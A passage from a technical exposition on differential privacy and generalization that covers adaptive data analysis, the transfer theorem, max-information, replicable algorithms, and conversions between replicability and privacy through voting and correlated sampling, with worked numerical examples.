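for any neighbours S and S′ and any test point z. The expected loss on the right is at most 1, so the two expected losses differ by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) state the result in this form in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the algorithm has uniform stability of about 0.105.

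This can be a large overestimate. For the noisy average of 1,000 flips with ε = 0.5, it gives 0.65, but the expected loss changes by at most 0.001, because the noise has the same distribution for both datasets and the average changes by only 0.001.

Uniform stability does not imply differential privacy. Regularised least squares chooses the function g with the smallest average squared error plus λ‖g‖². Bousquet and Elisseeff show that, for bounded data and a fixed λ, its uniform stability parameter shrinks like 1/n. But the method is deterministic and its output depends on the data, so it cannot be differentially private for any δ below 1. If every input is 1, for instance, it returns the average label divided by 1 + λ, so anyone who knows λ and all the labels but one can compute the missing label, just as they could from an exact average.

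Feldman and Vondrák note that adding noise to the output of a uniformly stable learning algorithm usually makes it private. In regularised least squares, changing one example changes the learned function only slightly, so a little noise can hide the change. Stability of the loss alone would not be enough, because two outputs can have almost the same loss and still reveal different things about the data.

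### When later questions depend on earlier answers

So far the algorithm has run once. In practice, researchers look at a dataset, form an idea and test it on the same data. This is *adaptive data analysis*, in which later questions depend on earlier answers.

Suppose a researcher has records of 1,000 people, each with a yes-or-no label and 10,000 yes-or-no features. Unknown to the researcher, every label and feature was set by an independent fair coin flip, so no classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on new people. The researcher keeps the features that agree with the label for at least 532 people, two standard deviations above the expected 500. About 230 features pass by chance. The researcher then predicts each person's label by a majority vote of these features and measures the accuracy of these predictions on the same 1,000 people.

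On average, each selected feature agrees with the label for 53.7% of the sample. A majority vote of 230 such features is right for about 87% of the sample, but for only 50% of new people. A researcher who forgets that the classifier came from the same data could wrongly conclude from Hoeffding's inequality that 87% is within 5 percentage points of its true accuracy, with only a 1.3% chance of error.

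The measurements that led to this classifier were reasonably accurate. With probability 99%, all 10,000 agreement rates are within 9 percentage points of the true 50%. Selection picks out small deviations that all favour the label, and the vote adds them up.

*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) notes that if an analyst fixes k statistical queries in advance, the largest error is of order √(log k/n). It also counts *rounds* of adaptivity, where the queries in each round may depend on answers from earlier rounds. The feature example has two rounds, with 10,000 queries about single features in the first and one query about the vote in the second.

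The safest remedy is to use fresh data for each question. But splitting n examples equally among k questions raises the error to about √(k/n), so reaching the same accuracy on 1,000 questions takes roughly 1,000 times as much data as on one.

### What survives reuse

Privacy limits the damage from reuse because of two properties. One is *post-processing*, the rule that made it safe to divide a noisy count of heads by n. If A is private, applying any function f to its output preserves privacy, as long as f does not use the data again. This is because f(A(S)) is in a set O exactly when A(S) is in the set of outputs that f maps into O, and the privacy inequality already applies to that set.

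Differential privacy also has a *composition* property. Suppose an analyst sees the answer a₁ of one ε-private algorithm and then picks a second ε-private algorithm to run on the same data. The probability of the pair (a₁, a₂) is the probability of a₁ times the probability of a₂ given a₁. Changing one record changes each of these probabilities by at most a factor of e^ε, so the pair is 2ε-private. After k steps, the privacy parameter is at most kε. If we allow a small δ, the parameter grows only in proportion to √k, as long as ε is small.

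A bound on the loss has no such protection. Bun and colleagues give the example of a classifier that hides its training data in its low-order bits. Suppose a stable regression algorithm returns a weight such as 0.4173, and we modify the algorithm to write the training set, coded as digits, after the twentieth decimal place. For ordinary bounded data, this changes the loss on any test point negligibly, so the modified algorithm is still uniformly stable and its own loss still generalises.

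But an analyst can read the digits and build a lookup table that gives the correct label for every training example and guesses the label of any other point. If the labels are fair coin flips and the inputs never repeat, the table is right on 100% of the sample and 50% of new data.

No differentially private algorithm with small ε and δ could leak enough information to build this table. If one could, the table would be a post-processed private output, so the stability bound would limit its expected gap to at most e^ε − 1 + δ. With ε = 0.1 and negligible δ, that limit is about 0.105, but the table's actual gap is 0.5.

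### The transfer theorem

The *transfer theorem* extends this reasoning to a series of statistical queries that an analyst sends to a mechanism holding the data. The analyst may choose each query after seeing all the earlier answers. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved the first such theorem in 2015, and Raef Bassily and colleagues sharpened it in 2016. Christopher Jung and colleagues gave a simpler proof with better constants in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (2019).

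Suppose the conversation as a whole is (ε, δ)-private. Suppose also that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within α of the query's average *on the sample*. Then, for any c, d > 0, every answer is within

α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the query's average *on the population*, except with probability at most β/c + δ/d. *Improved Generalization Guarantees in Restricted Data Models* (2022) quotes the theorem in this form and points out that the probability covers both the draw of the sample and the random choices made during the conversation.

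For example, if α = 0.02, ε = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 10⁻⁶, then with c = 0.01 and d = 0.005, all the answers are within 0.092 of the truth with probability at least 99.88%.

The proof compares both the answers and the true values with each query's posterior mean. The posterior distribution describes how likely each possible sample is, given the finished *transcript* (the list of queries and answers). A query's posterior mean is its average over this distribution.

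1. The answers are close to the posterior means. If we replace the sample with a new one drawn from the posterior, the sample and transcript together have the same distribution as before. So the recorded answers are usually within α of the query averages on the new sample too, and hence usually close to the means of those averages.
2. The posterior means are close to the truth. By Bayes' rule, the transcript multiplies the probability that record i has the value z by Pr[transcript | zᵢ = z] / Pr[transcript]. With pure privacy, this ratio is at most e^ε, because changing one record changes the probability of a transcript by at most that factor. A query with values between 0 and 1 therefore has a posterior mean at most e^ε − 1 above its true mean, and a similar argument bounds it from below.

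The terms with c and d pay for turning statements about averages into statements about probabilities, and for a δ above 0.

To answer k queries privately, the mechanism can add Gaussian noise to each sample average. For a total privacy parameter ε, composition allows about ε/√k per answer, which requires noise of order √k/(εn). The total error is then roughly ε + √k/(εn), ignoring logarithms. Setting ε to about k^(1/4)/√n minimises this error, which is then of the same order. Achieving an error of α therefore takes about √k/α² examples, compared with about k/α² if every query used fresh data.

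With the parameters in the example above, standard bounds for Gaussian noise guarantee accurate answers to 10,000 adaptive queries with about 3.2 million examples, and to a million queries with about 36 million. Using fresh data for each query would take about 10 million and 1.3 billion examples, respectively. The researcher with data on 1,000 people has far too little for either method to guarantee accurate answers to 10,000 queries.

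For a fixed accuracy, n examples can thus support about n² adaptive queries, as *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) notes. In general, the dependence on k cannot be improved, because k adaptive queries need at least order √k examples even for a small constant error. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) uses this lower bound to study benchmarks, where developers can use feedback on one submission to adapt the next. Fewer examples can be enough when the queries are related. *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) replaces √k in the sample size with a measure of the complexity of the whole set of queries, which is at most √k.

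### Max-information

The transfer theorem concerns averages, but an analyst may also want to use p-values or other tests on data that have already influenced the choice of test. *Max-information* handles any such use. An algorithm A has (ε, δ)-max-information, for samples of independent examples, if for every distribution D and every set O of pairs of an output and a sample,

Pr[(A(S), S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[(A(S), S′) ∈ O] + δ,

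where S and S′ are independent samples from D. On the left, the output meets the sample that produced it. On the right, it meets a fresh one.

Suppose an output fits a fresh sample much better than the population with probability at most q. If the algorithm that chose the output has (ε, δ)-max-information, the output fits the original sample much better than the population with probability at most e^ε · q + δ. For example, the average loss of a fixed classifier on 1,000 fresh examples differs from its true value by more than 0.05 with probability at most 1.3%. If an algorithm with (1, 0.001)-max-information chose the classifier, that probability is at most 3.8% on the original sample. An analyst can therefore reuse the sample by setting a stricter threshold for significance.

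Bounds on max-information, like privacy guarantees, still hold after post-processing. A sufficiently private algorithm also has bounded max-information on independent examples, which matters when converting private algorithms into replicable ones.

### Why replicable outputs generalise

Replicability gives a more direct argument. For fixed random bits r, let the canonical output z_r be the most likely output on a fresh sample S. Two runs that share r but use independent samples agree with probability at most Pr[A(S; r) = z_r], because no output is more likely than z_r. For a ρ-replicable algorithm, the probability of agreement averaged over r is at least 1 − ρ, so the algorithm returns z_r with at least that probability over S and r.

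Now z_r depends on the bits and on the population, but not on the sample. If the output is a classifier, Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to z_r as if somebody had chosen it before collecting the data. The gap of the actual output exceeds τ in absolute value with probability at most

ρ + 2e^(−2nτ²).

With ρ = 0.01, n = 1,000 and τ = 0.05, this is about 2.3%. It does not depend on the VC dimension or the number of possible outputs.

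The same argument bounds max-information. Replacing A(S; r) with z_r changes the probability of any event by at most ρ, and z_r is independent of both S and S′ once r is fixed. Making this replacement once on each side of the definition shows that a ρ-replicable algorithm has (0, 2ρ)-max-information, even if it also outputs r.

Replicability therefore protects later analyses too. If a replicable algorithm selects the features, then with probability at least 1 − ρ it returns a list that does not depend on the particular sample. A classifier trained on those features with the same data can still overfit in the ordinary way, but the selection adds no hidden bias. The regression algorithm with the hidden digits is not replicable, because a different sample would give different digits.

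Unlike the Hoeffding term, ρ does not shrink as n grows. For any n, an algorithm could publish its whole dataset for 1% of seeds, return a fixed answer for the rest, and still be 0.01-replicable. The argument also requires the seed r to be independent of the data S. If a researcher tries many seeds and publishes the one with the lowest training error, r depends on S, and z_r may too.

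## How is a replicable algorithm made private?

A replicable algorithm can still leak its data, for example by outputting the full dataset for 1% of seeds. But if we run the algorithm on many separate datasets with the same seed, its useful answer will usually be the same each time, while anything it leaks will differ. We can therefore get privacy by publishing only an answer that many of the runs share.

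### Voting on the answer

Let A be a ρ-replicable algorithm that solves a statistical task with n examples. To solve the task privately, collect kn examples and proceed as follows:

1. Divide the examples into k blocks of n, and draw one string of random bits r.
2. Run A on every block with the same r. Each output counts as one vote.
3. Use a private selection rule to return an output with many votes.

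Each record lies in only one block, so changing it can change that block's vote in any way but can't affect the other votes. The selection rule therefore only has to hide a change to one vote. This argument holds for every dataset and every r and doesn't depend on replicability, so the resulting algorithm is private even if the data are not a random sample.

Replicability matters for accuracy, because a useful answer needs many votes. If ρ = 0.01 and k = 100, each of the last 99 blocks returns a different output from the first with probability at most 0.01, so the expected number that differ is at most 0.99. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given positive value is at most its mean divided by that value. So 26 or more blocks differ from the first with probability at most 0.99/26, or about 3.8%. Otherwise, at least 75 blocks, including the first,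 return the same output. *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses the same kind of argument for learners whose output distributions, rather than outputs, are close on two samples.

The popular output is probably correct too. If A fails with probability β, the expected number of wrong votes is 100β, so 75 or more votes are wrong with probability at most 4β/3.

### Counting the votes privately

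Simply publishing the winner would not be private. If one output has 51 votes and another has 50, changing a single record can reverse their order. A standard selection rule adds noise to the counts and ignores outputs with few votes:

1. For every output with at least one vote, add independent Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to its number of votes.
2. Discard every output whose noisy count is below the threshold t = 1 + (2/ε) · ln(2/δ).
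3. Return the remaining output with the highest noisy count, or no answer if none remains.

*Differentially Private Release of Hierarchical Origin/Destination Data with a TopDown Approach* (2024) gives the first two steps with these constants and notes that together they are (ε, δ)-private. The third step only processes their result. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (2025) credits Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues with showing, in 2009, that a threshold makes it unnecessary to add noise to counts of zero. This saves a lot of work when A has very many possible outputs, because the rule only has to process those that received votes.

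To see why the rule is private, suppose that changing a record moves one vote from output a to output b. If a has at least one vote both before and after the change, its count falls by 1, and with the noise added, this changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^(ε/2). The same is true of b, whose count rises by 1, and the two factors multiply to e^ε.

The difficulty is an output whose count changes between 0 and 1. With no votes, the rule can never return it. With one vote, the rule might, and no factor e^ε can make up for a probability of zero. The δ in the definition of privacy has to cover this case. The probability that a single vote passes the threshold is

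Pr[1 + Y ≥ t] = ½ · e^(−ε(t − 1)/2) = δ/4,

where Y is the noise. At most two outputs can be in this position, so the total stays below δ. Bun, Nissim and Stemmer (2018), in *Simultaneous Private Learning of Multiple Concepts*, prove the privacy of a similar rule by going through the same cases.

The factor log(1/δ) in the number of blocks also comes from this calculation. The tail of Laplace noise shrinks exponentially, so hiding a single vote requires a threshold of order log(1/δ)/ε. The correct output must get more votes than that, so k must also be of order log(1/δ)/ε.

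Pure privacy would require a different rule, because any output that could win on some dataset would need a positive probability on every dataset, even those where it gets no votes. The exponential mechanism meets this requirement when each output's score is its number of votes, but its error bound grows with the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. With 2^1000 possible outputs and ε = 1, the bound allows it to choose an output with about 1,400 fewer votes than the winner, so it would need thousands of blocks. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) proves an impossibility result for conversions from replicability to pure privacy.

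### An example with 100 blocks

Let ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and k = 100. The noise has scale 2 and the threshold is about 30. If 90 blocks agree, the noisy count for their output falls below the threshold only if the noise is below −60, which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. With only 30 blocks in total, even a unanimous vote would fail about half the time, and with 40 it would fail about 0.3% of the time. Reducing δ a millionfold, to 10⁻¹², raises the threshold only to about 58.

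Suppose each block holds 187,000 flips of a fair coin, and A is the random-grid estimator with cells of width 0.08. If the shared offset is 0.03, practically all 100 blocks vote for 0.47. If A returned 7 for perfectly alternating flips and one block contained such flips, 7 would get one vote, and the rule would publish it with a probability of at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

If the offset is 0.02, there is a boundary at 0.5 and the vote splits. Suppose 0.46 gets 52 votes and 0.54 gets 48. Both counts are well above the threshold, and the noise makes the runner-up win about 14% of the time. With a lead of 20 votes, the runner-up would win only about once in 7,000 runs. A small lead does not weaken the privacy guarantee. It doesn't reduce accuracy here either, because both answers are within 0.04 of the true value and the reduction can output a different correct answer on each run.

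A vote that scatters widely is more of a problem. If 20 outputs get five votes each, the rule almost always returns no answer.

The reduction can use far more data than necessary. In the coin example it uses 18.7 million flips, whereas adding Laplace noise directly to the average gives a private estimate of similar accuracy with just over 1,200. The reduction is more useful for tasks that have no such direct method.

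### Unlucky random bits

All the blocks share r, so adding more blocks does not help if r is a bad choice. If A returns a different output on every sample for 1% of random strings, the reduction fails at least about 1% of the time, whatever k is. A more replicable algorithm could lower this failure rate, but the data needed per block typically grow as 1/ρ². Going from 1% to 0.01% could require 10,000 times as much data per block.

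Bun and colleagues use several random strings instead. If A is 0.01-replicable, at least 90% of strings are good, meaning that with the string fixed, A returns one canonical output on at least 90% of samples. With six independent strings, the probability that none is good is at most one in a million. They run A on a separate group of blocks for each string, pool all the votes and apply the selection rule once. If each string gets 100 blocks, the canonical output of a good string receives at least 70 of the 600 votes, except with probability below 10⁻⁸.

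We must also show that a wrong output is unlikely to get many votes. If A fails with probability β = 10⁻⁶, the expected number of wrong votes among the 600 is 0.0006. By Markov's inequality, the probability of 30 or more wrong votes is then at most 0.00002, or 20β. A wrong output with fewer than 30 votes has almost no chance of beating one with 70.

A cruder argument would require all 600 votes to be correct, which could multiply the failure probability by 600. That matters little in PAC learning, where fresh data can show whether a classifier is accurate and β is cheap to reduce. In a general statistical task, there may be no way to check an answer. Bun and colleagues' argument needs only that wrong votes are rare. With order log(1/β) strings, the final failure probability is O(β log(1/β)), and the number of examples is

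n · O(log(1/δ) · log(1/β)/ε + log²(1/β)).

Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, removed the logarithm from the failure probability by counting the votes for each string separately. They accept a string's most common output only if its noisy count is above 70% of that string's blocks, and return one of the accepted outputs at random. One record still affects the votes for only one string, so using more strings does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

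A wrong output is likely to be accepted only if A errs on at least half of all samples with that string. By Markov's inequality, this happens for at most a 2β fraction of strings, and about half or more of the strings lead to a correct accepted output. A random choice among the accepted outputs is therefore rarely wrong, and the total failure probability is at most 5β. The method needs n · O(log(1/β) · (log(1/β) + log(1/δ))/ε) examples, which is slightly more than before when ε is small, because the log²(1/β) term is now also divided by ε.

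### From global stability to shared bits

Bun, Livni and Moran used the voting argument to make globally stable learners private before replicability was defined. Such a learner's recurring output h must be an accurate classifier here, but it may appear with only a small probability η, so many blocks are needed for h to get enough votes. If η is 1%, for example, h gets about 60 votes from 6,000 blocks.

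Other classifiers may be just as common as h, and global stability does not guarantee that they are accurate. Bun, Livni and Moran therefore publish a list of all the common outputs, at most 2/η of them, with a noisy-count rule like the one above. They then use the exponential mechanism on fresh examples to choose a classifier with a low error from the list. For a learner that takes m examples, the whole procedure needs

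O(m · log(1/(ηβδ))/(ηε) + log(1/(ηβ))/(αε))

examples, where α is the permitted error. The factor 1/η can be enormous. Their learner for a class with Littlestone dimension d has an η that is doubly exponentially small in d.

In *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling*, Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi (2021) avoid this drawback by letting the runs share random bits. They call a learner (η, ν)-*pseudo-globally stable* if, for at least a fraction ν of random strings r, it returns one particular classifier h_r on at least a fraction η of samples. They also require h_r to have error at most α for all but at most a fraction β of strings.

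Apart from this accuracy requirement, pseudo-global stability is the two-parameter definition of replicability, except that its parameters are probabilities of success instead of failure. For example, a (0.9, 0.95)-pseudo-globally stable learner is (0.1, 0.05)-replicable. In their reduction to privacy, Ghazi and colleagues assume that the random bits are good with probability at least 1 − β/3, so one string of random bits is enough, with O(log(1/(δβ))/ε) blocks.

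### Protecting everything one person contributes

Ghazi and colleagues wanted to protect people who contribute many records each, such as phone users whose messages help train a keyboard. Ordinary differential privacy may not protect them at all, because if a user contributes 1,000 records and ε is 1, changing all of them could multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^1000. *User-level privacy* requires the usual (ε, δ) inequality to hold when all of one user's records change at once.

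The voting reduction provides user-level privacy if each block is one user's data, because changing everything that a user contributed changes only one vote. A block can also combine several users' data, as long as nobody's records are in more than one block.

The number of users can be small. Ghazi and colleagues proved that O(log(1/(δβ))/ε) users are enough to learn any class with a finite Littlestone dimension d, if each user has a number of examples polynomial in d/α. A class with a larger d requires more examples from each user but not more users. Earlier researchers had conjectured, for a somewhat different setting, that no such bound was possible.

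Accuracy requires the users' examples to come from the same distribution. If people's writing habits differ too much, their votes may be too spread out for the rule to return an answer, but the privacy guarantee still holds.

For sufficiently rich classes, no method works with far fewer than log(1/δ)/ε users, however many examples each one has. Replacing users one at a time, as in the argument for records, shows that with k users and kε well below ln(1/δ), a set of outputs that is likely on one dataset has probability at least about e^(−kε) on every other. Running the learner somewhat more than e^(kε) times on a single fixed dataset would therefore produce a list of classifiers that probably includes a good one for any distribution the class can label perfectly. But a rich class has no list that short that works for every such distribution.

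So far, a trusted party has seen the votes and added the noise. In the *local model*, there is no trusted party, so users randomise their own messages before sending them. The noise in each count is of order √(k log|U|)/ε, where U is the set of possible outputs. For the k votes to exceed this noise, k must be at least of order log|U|/ε².

This can still greatly reduce the number of users needed. A parity function reports whether a fixed subset of d input bits contains an odd number of 1s, so there are 2^d parity functions. Ghazi and colleagues show that about d/ε² users with about d³ examples each are enough to learn them in the local model. If each user has only one example, the number of users must be exponential in d.

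Ghazi and colleagues left open whether ordinary private algorithms could be made private at user level for tasks other than PAC learning, such as regression. Bun and colleagues showed that this is possible for any statistical task with finitely many possible outputs. They first convert the private algorithm into a replicable one and then let each user cast one vote. Each user needs roughly the square of the number of examples the original algorithm used.

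## How is a private algorithm made replicable?

Suppose two laboratories each flip a fair coin a million times, add Laplace noise of scale 0.01 to the fraction of heads, and round the result to the nearest thousandth between 0 and 1. The two fractions differ by about 0.0006 on average, which is tiny compared with the noise, so both laboratories draw their answers from almost the same distribution. But if each laboratory draws its own noise, their answers match only about one time in 40. If they add the same noise, their answers match only about half the time, because a rounding boundary often falls between the two results.

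The noise already hides the difference between two whole samples, so the laboratories only need a better way to use their shared random bits. *Correlated sampling* would make them agree at least 94% of the time without changing the distribution of either one's answers. Bun and colleagues use it to convert private algorithms into replicable ones. Most of their proof shows that the output distribution of every sufficiently private algorithm, like that of this noisy average, is nearly the same for almost every sample.

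### Drawing the same output from two similar distributions

Suppose the possible outputs are a, b and c. One laboratory has to draw from P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the other from Q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and neither knows the other's distribution. The total variation distance between P and Q is 0.1.

The two laboratories could share one random number u between 0 and 1. Each would divide that range into consecutive intervals, one for each output and as long as that output's probability, and return the output whose interval contains u. This works well for P and Q but can fail completely for other pairs. Suppose one distribution is uniform on the integers 1 to 10 and the other is uniform on 2 to 11. The distance between them is again 0.1, but with u = 0.25 the first laboratory returns 3 and the second returns 4, and they disagree for every other u too.

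Correlated sampling works for every pair of distributions on a finite set:

1. Both laboratories use the shared bits to generate the same long list of pairs. Each pair consists of an output, chosen uniformly from all the possible outputs, and a height, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Each laboratory goes down the list and returns the output in the first pair whose height is below its own probability for that output.

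If the list begins (c, 0.9), (a, 0.3), both laboratories reject the first pair and return a. If it begins (c, 0.9), (a, 0.45), (b, 0.35), the first laboratory returns a because 0.45 is below 0.5, but the second rejects (a, 0.45) because 0.45 is above 0.4, and returns b.

Each laboratory accepts an output with a chance proportional to that output's probability, so its answer has the right distribution. The answers agree if both laboratories accept the first pair that at least one of them accepts. That pair's height is below the larger of the two probabilities for its output, and these larger probabilities add up to 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.1. Both laboratories accept the pair if its height is also below the smaller probability, and the smaller ones add up to 0.9. So the answers agree with probability at least 0.9/1.1 and differ with probability at most 2(0.1)/(1.1), or about 0.18. The exact probability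 that they differ is about 0.12 in this example, because a laboratory that rejects the pair may still find the same output further down the list.

For distributions at distance d, the two sums are 1 + d and 1 − d, so the outputs differ with probability at most 2d/(1 + d). This bound does not depend on the number of possible outputs, but a large number can make the procedure very slow.

Thomas Holenstein published this method for general distributions in 2007, and Andrei Broder had used a version for uniform distributions ten years earlier. Somebody who knew both P and Q could make the draws differ with probability only d. Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues (2016) proved in *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* that this probability can nearly double when each laboratory knows only its own distribution. In their proof, each laboratory holds a random set that contains each of many outputs with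 probability 1 − d, and it must return a member of its set. Its best reply to any strategy is to return the member that the other laboratory returns most often, so the best they can do is follow a common ranking. They then agree only if the highest-ranked output across the two sets belongs to both, which has probability (1 − d)/(1 + d).

Ghazi and colleagues brought correlated sampling to private learning. In their method for finite Littlestone dimension, each user runs a learner many times on their own data. Each run returns a list of classifiers, and one particular good classifier appears in a noticeable share of the lists. Each user then turns the frequencies of the classifiers in their lists into a probability distribution. These distributions are similar across users because the data come from the same source, so correlated sampling makes nearly all the users vote for the same classifier.

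### Perfect generalization

Correlated sampling makes an algorithm replicable if its output distributions on two independent samples are usually close. *Perfect generalization*, which Cummings and colleagues and, independently, Bassily and Freund introduced in 2016, guarantees this. An algorithm A is (θ, ε, δ)-perfectly generalizing if, for every distribution D, there is an output distribution Sim_D such that, with probability at least 1 − θ over the sample S, every set O of outputs satisfies

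e^(−ε) · (Sim_D[O] − δ) ≤ Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Sim_D[O] + δ.

The distribution Sim_D may depend on the population but not on the sample, so anyone who knew the population could imitate the algorithm's output without seeing the sample.

In the coin example, Sim_D can be the distribution of p plus the noise, rounded the same way. The average of a million flips is within 0.001 of p for at least about 95% of samples, and shifting Laplace noise of scale 0.01 by 0.001 changes its density by a factor of at most e^0.1. The noisy average is therefore about (0.05, 0.1, 0)-perfectly generalizing.

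The conversion requires only the right-hand inequality, which Bun and colleagues call *one-way* perfect generalization. Since e^ε · Sim_D[O] is at most Sim_D[O] + e^ε − 1, for a typical sample S the probability of any event under A(S) exceeds its probability under Sim_D by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. The same bound holds in the other direction, because if an event is less likely under A(S), its complement is more likely by the same amount. The total variation distance between A(S) and Sim_D is therefore at most e^ε − 1 + δ, and the distance between the output distributions for two typical samples is at most twice that. Bun and colleagues conclude that correlated sampling makes the algorithm 4(θ + 2ε + δ)-replicable.

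The converted algorithm has exactly the same output distribution as the original on every dataset, so it is just as accurate. It is also just as private, as long as nobody who sees the output knows the random seed. Once the seed is public, the output is a deterministic function of the data and is no longer private.

### From privacy to perfect generalization

Replacing all m records one at a time can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^(εm), which is close to 1 only if ε is well below 1/m. But this is the bound for the worst pair of datasets. When both samples come from the same distribution, the effects of the replacements mostly cancel.

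Max-information makes this precise. Its two parameters are written here as (κ, ξ) to distinguish them from the privacy parameters ε and δ. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues bounded the max-information of purely differentially private algorithms. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) extended the result to approximate differential privacy in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*.

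Both bounds concern how much likelier an output a and a sample x = (x₁, ..., xₘ) are together than they would be if they were independent. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum with one term for each record:

ln(Pr[xᵢ | a, x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁] / Pr[xᵢ]).

The term for record i measures how much the output changes the probability of xᵢ for someone who already knows the earlier records. With pure privacy, the term is between −ε and ε. Its average is much smaller, at most of order ε², because some values of xᵢ become more likely and others less likely. Suppose xᵢ is a fair coin flip and the output raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.505. The term is then about 0.01 for heads and −0.01 for tails, and its average is 0.00005.

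The sum of the m terms is therefore at most about ε²m on average and varies by about ε√m. Both are small if ε is well below 1/√m. For pure privacy, Rogers and colleagues quote the bound

κ = ε²m/2 + ε√(m ln(2/ξ)/2),

which holds for every ξ above 0. With approximate privacy, a few terms can be much larger. Rogers and colleagues show that such terms rarely occur and add a quantity of order m√(δ/ε) to both κ and ξ, so δ/ε must be well below 1/m².

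The proof requires independent records. If all m records were copies of one another, changing the original would change every copy, and the effects would add up instead of cancelling. An earlier analysis of the same data can also destroy independence, because the records can become dependent once its output is known. Rogers and colleagues construct an example in which an analyst runs an algorithm with few possible outputs, then a private algorithm, and can recover the whole dataset.

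Bun and colleagues then show that bounded max-information implies one-way perfect generalization. Let Sim_D be the distribution of A(S′) for a fresh sample S′. Call an output *bad* for S if it is at least e^(2κ) times as likely under A(S) as under Sim_D, and let b be the probability that A(S) is bad for S.

1. By the definition of max-information, b is at most e^κ times the probability that A(S′) is bad for S, plus ξ.
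2. Bad outputs for S are at least e^(2κ) times rarer under A(S′) than under A(S), so the probability that A(S′) is bad for S is at most e^(−2κ) · b.
3. Hence b ≤ e^(−κ) · b + ξ, which gives b ≤ ξ/(1 − e^(−κ)).

By Markov's inequality, for all but a fraction √b of samples, A returns a bad output with probability at most √b. Every other output is less than e^(2κ) times as likely under A as under Sim_D. So A is (√b, 2κ, √b)-one-way perfectly generalizing.

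Cummings and colleagues had already proved directly that purely private algorithms satisfy two-sided perfect generalization, but their bound on ε grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The bound proved through max-information does not depend on that number.

### Why the conversion takes about n² records

For replicability of order ρ on m records, Bun and colleagues use

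ε = ρ/√(8m log(1/ρ)) and δ ≤ ερ⁶/m².

A typical private algorithm has a fixed ε, such as 0.1, and a fixed sample size n. *Subsampling* can lower its ε. Collect m records, pick n of them at random, run the algorithm on those and ignore the rest. Changing a record has no effect unless the algorithm picks that record, which happens with probability n/m. Even then, the original guarantee limits the effect. The whole procedure is therefore private with

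ε′ = (n/m)(e^ε − 1) and δ′ = (n/m)δ.

Subsampling a non-private algorithm improves only δ, which is why publishing one random record in full satisfies the definition of differential privacy with ε′ = 0 and δ′ = 1/m.

If the m records are independent draws from D, so are the n records in the subsample, and the algorithm is as accurate as before. The extra records only reduce each record's influence.

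For small ε, ε′ is about nε/m, and it has to be at most about ρ/√m. Therefore m must be at least about n²ε²/ρ², ignoring logarithms. With ε fixed, this requirement grows quadratically in n/ρ because the limit on ε′ also falls as m increases.

Subsampling leaves the ratio δ/ε roughly unchanged, so the original algorithm's ratio must already be below about 1/m², or 1/n⁴.

As an example, take a purely private algorithm with ε = 0.1 that needs 1,000 records, and give it a billion. With ξ = 10⁻⁷, the bounds above give these values:

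| Stage | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Original algorithm on 1,000 records | ε = 0.1 |
| After subsampling from a billion records | ε′ ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Max-information | κ ≈ 0.0097, ξ = 10⁻⁷ |
| One-way perfect generalization | θ ≈ 0.0033, ε ≈ 0.0193, δ ≈ 0.0033 |
| Distance between the output distributions on two typical samples | At most 0.046 |
| After correlated sampling | Two runs disagree with probability at most 0.094 |

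Replacing the records one at a time would bound the change from one sample to another only by a factor of about e^105. Even the better bound can be far too loose for a particular algorithm. For example, a noisy average of 1,000 flips with ε = 0.1 also has noise of scale 0.01, and adding that noise directly to the average of a million flips gave 94% agreement.

When we know how an algorithm's sample complexity depends on ε, we can choose ε directly instead of subsampling. For instance, privately estimating a distribution over k values to within total variation distance α takes on the order of k/α² + k/(αε) examples. Setting ε to about ρ/√m makes the second term about k√m/(αρ), so m is about k²/(α²ρ²), up to logarithmic factors. Bun and colleagues used this method to obtain the first replicable algorithm for this task.

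The same calculation, applied to the exponential mechanism, shows that about log²|H|/(α²ρ²) examples are enough for agnostic learning of a finite class H. This matches the direct method with a random cut-off and a random order, though the direct method is still better in the realizable setting.

Some tasks need close to n² records, but others have replicable algorithms that need fewer. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) develops one for prediction sets, which are sets of values meant to contain the true answer with a chosen probability. The paper notes that converting a private method would quadratically increase the number of records needed and still require a shared seed.

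### Getting perfect generalization from a replicable algorithm

Perfect generalization also follows from replicability. If two runs with the same random bits usually return the same output, the output distributions on their two samples must usually be close. This argument gives ε = 0, but θ and δ are small only if ρ is small, and the sample size needed for replicability grows as 1/ρ². Lowering δ to about 10⁻⁶ this way could multiply the sample size by roughly 10¹².

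Bun and colleagues reach a small δ with far fewer samples by allowing a positive ε. They start with an algorithm for which at least 99% of random strings are good. A string is good if the algorithm, run with that string fixed, returns the same canonical output on at least 99% of samples.

1. Draw on the order of log(1/δ) random strings.
2. For each string, run the algorithm on t fresh samples, and record the most common output and its number of votes.
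3. Choose among the recorded outputs with the exponential mechanism, using the number of votes as the score.

With three strings, the probability that none is good is at most one in a million. A good string's canonical output very probably gets at least 90% of that string's votes, so the exponential mechanism almost always chooses an output with at least 80% of its string's votes. If we replace all the data, each vote count changes by only about √t. An output with 80% of its string's votes on the old data therefore still gets the most votes for that string on the new data, with nearly the same score.

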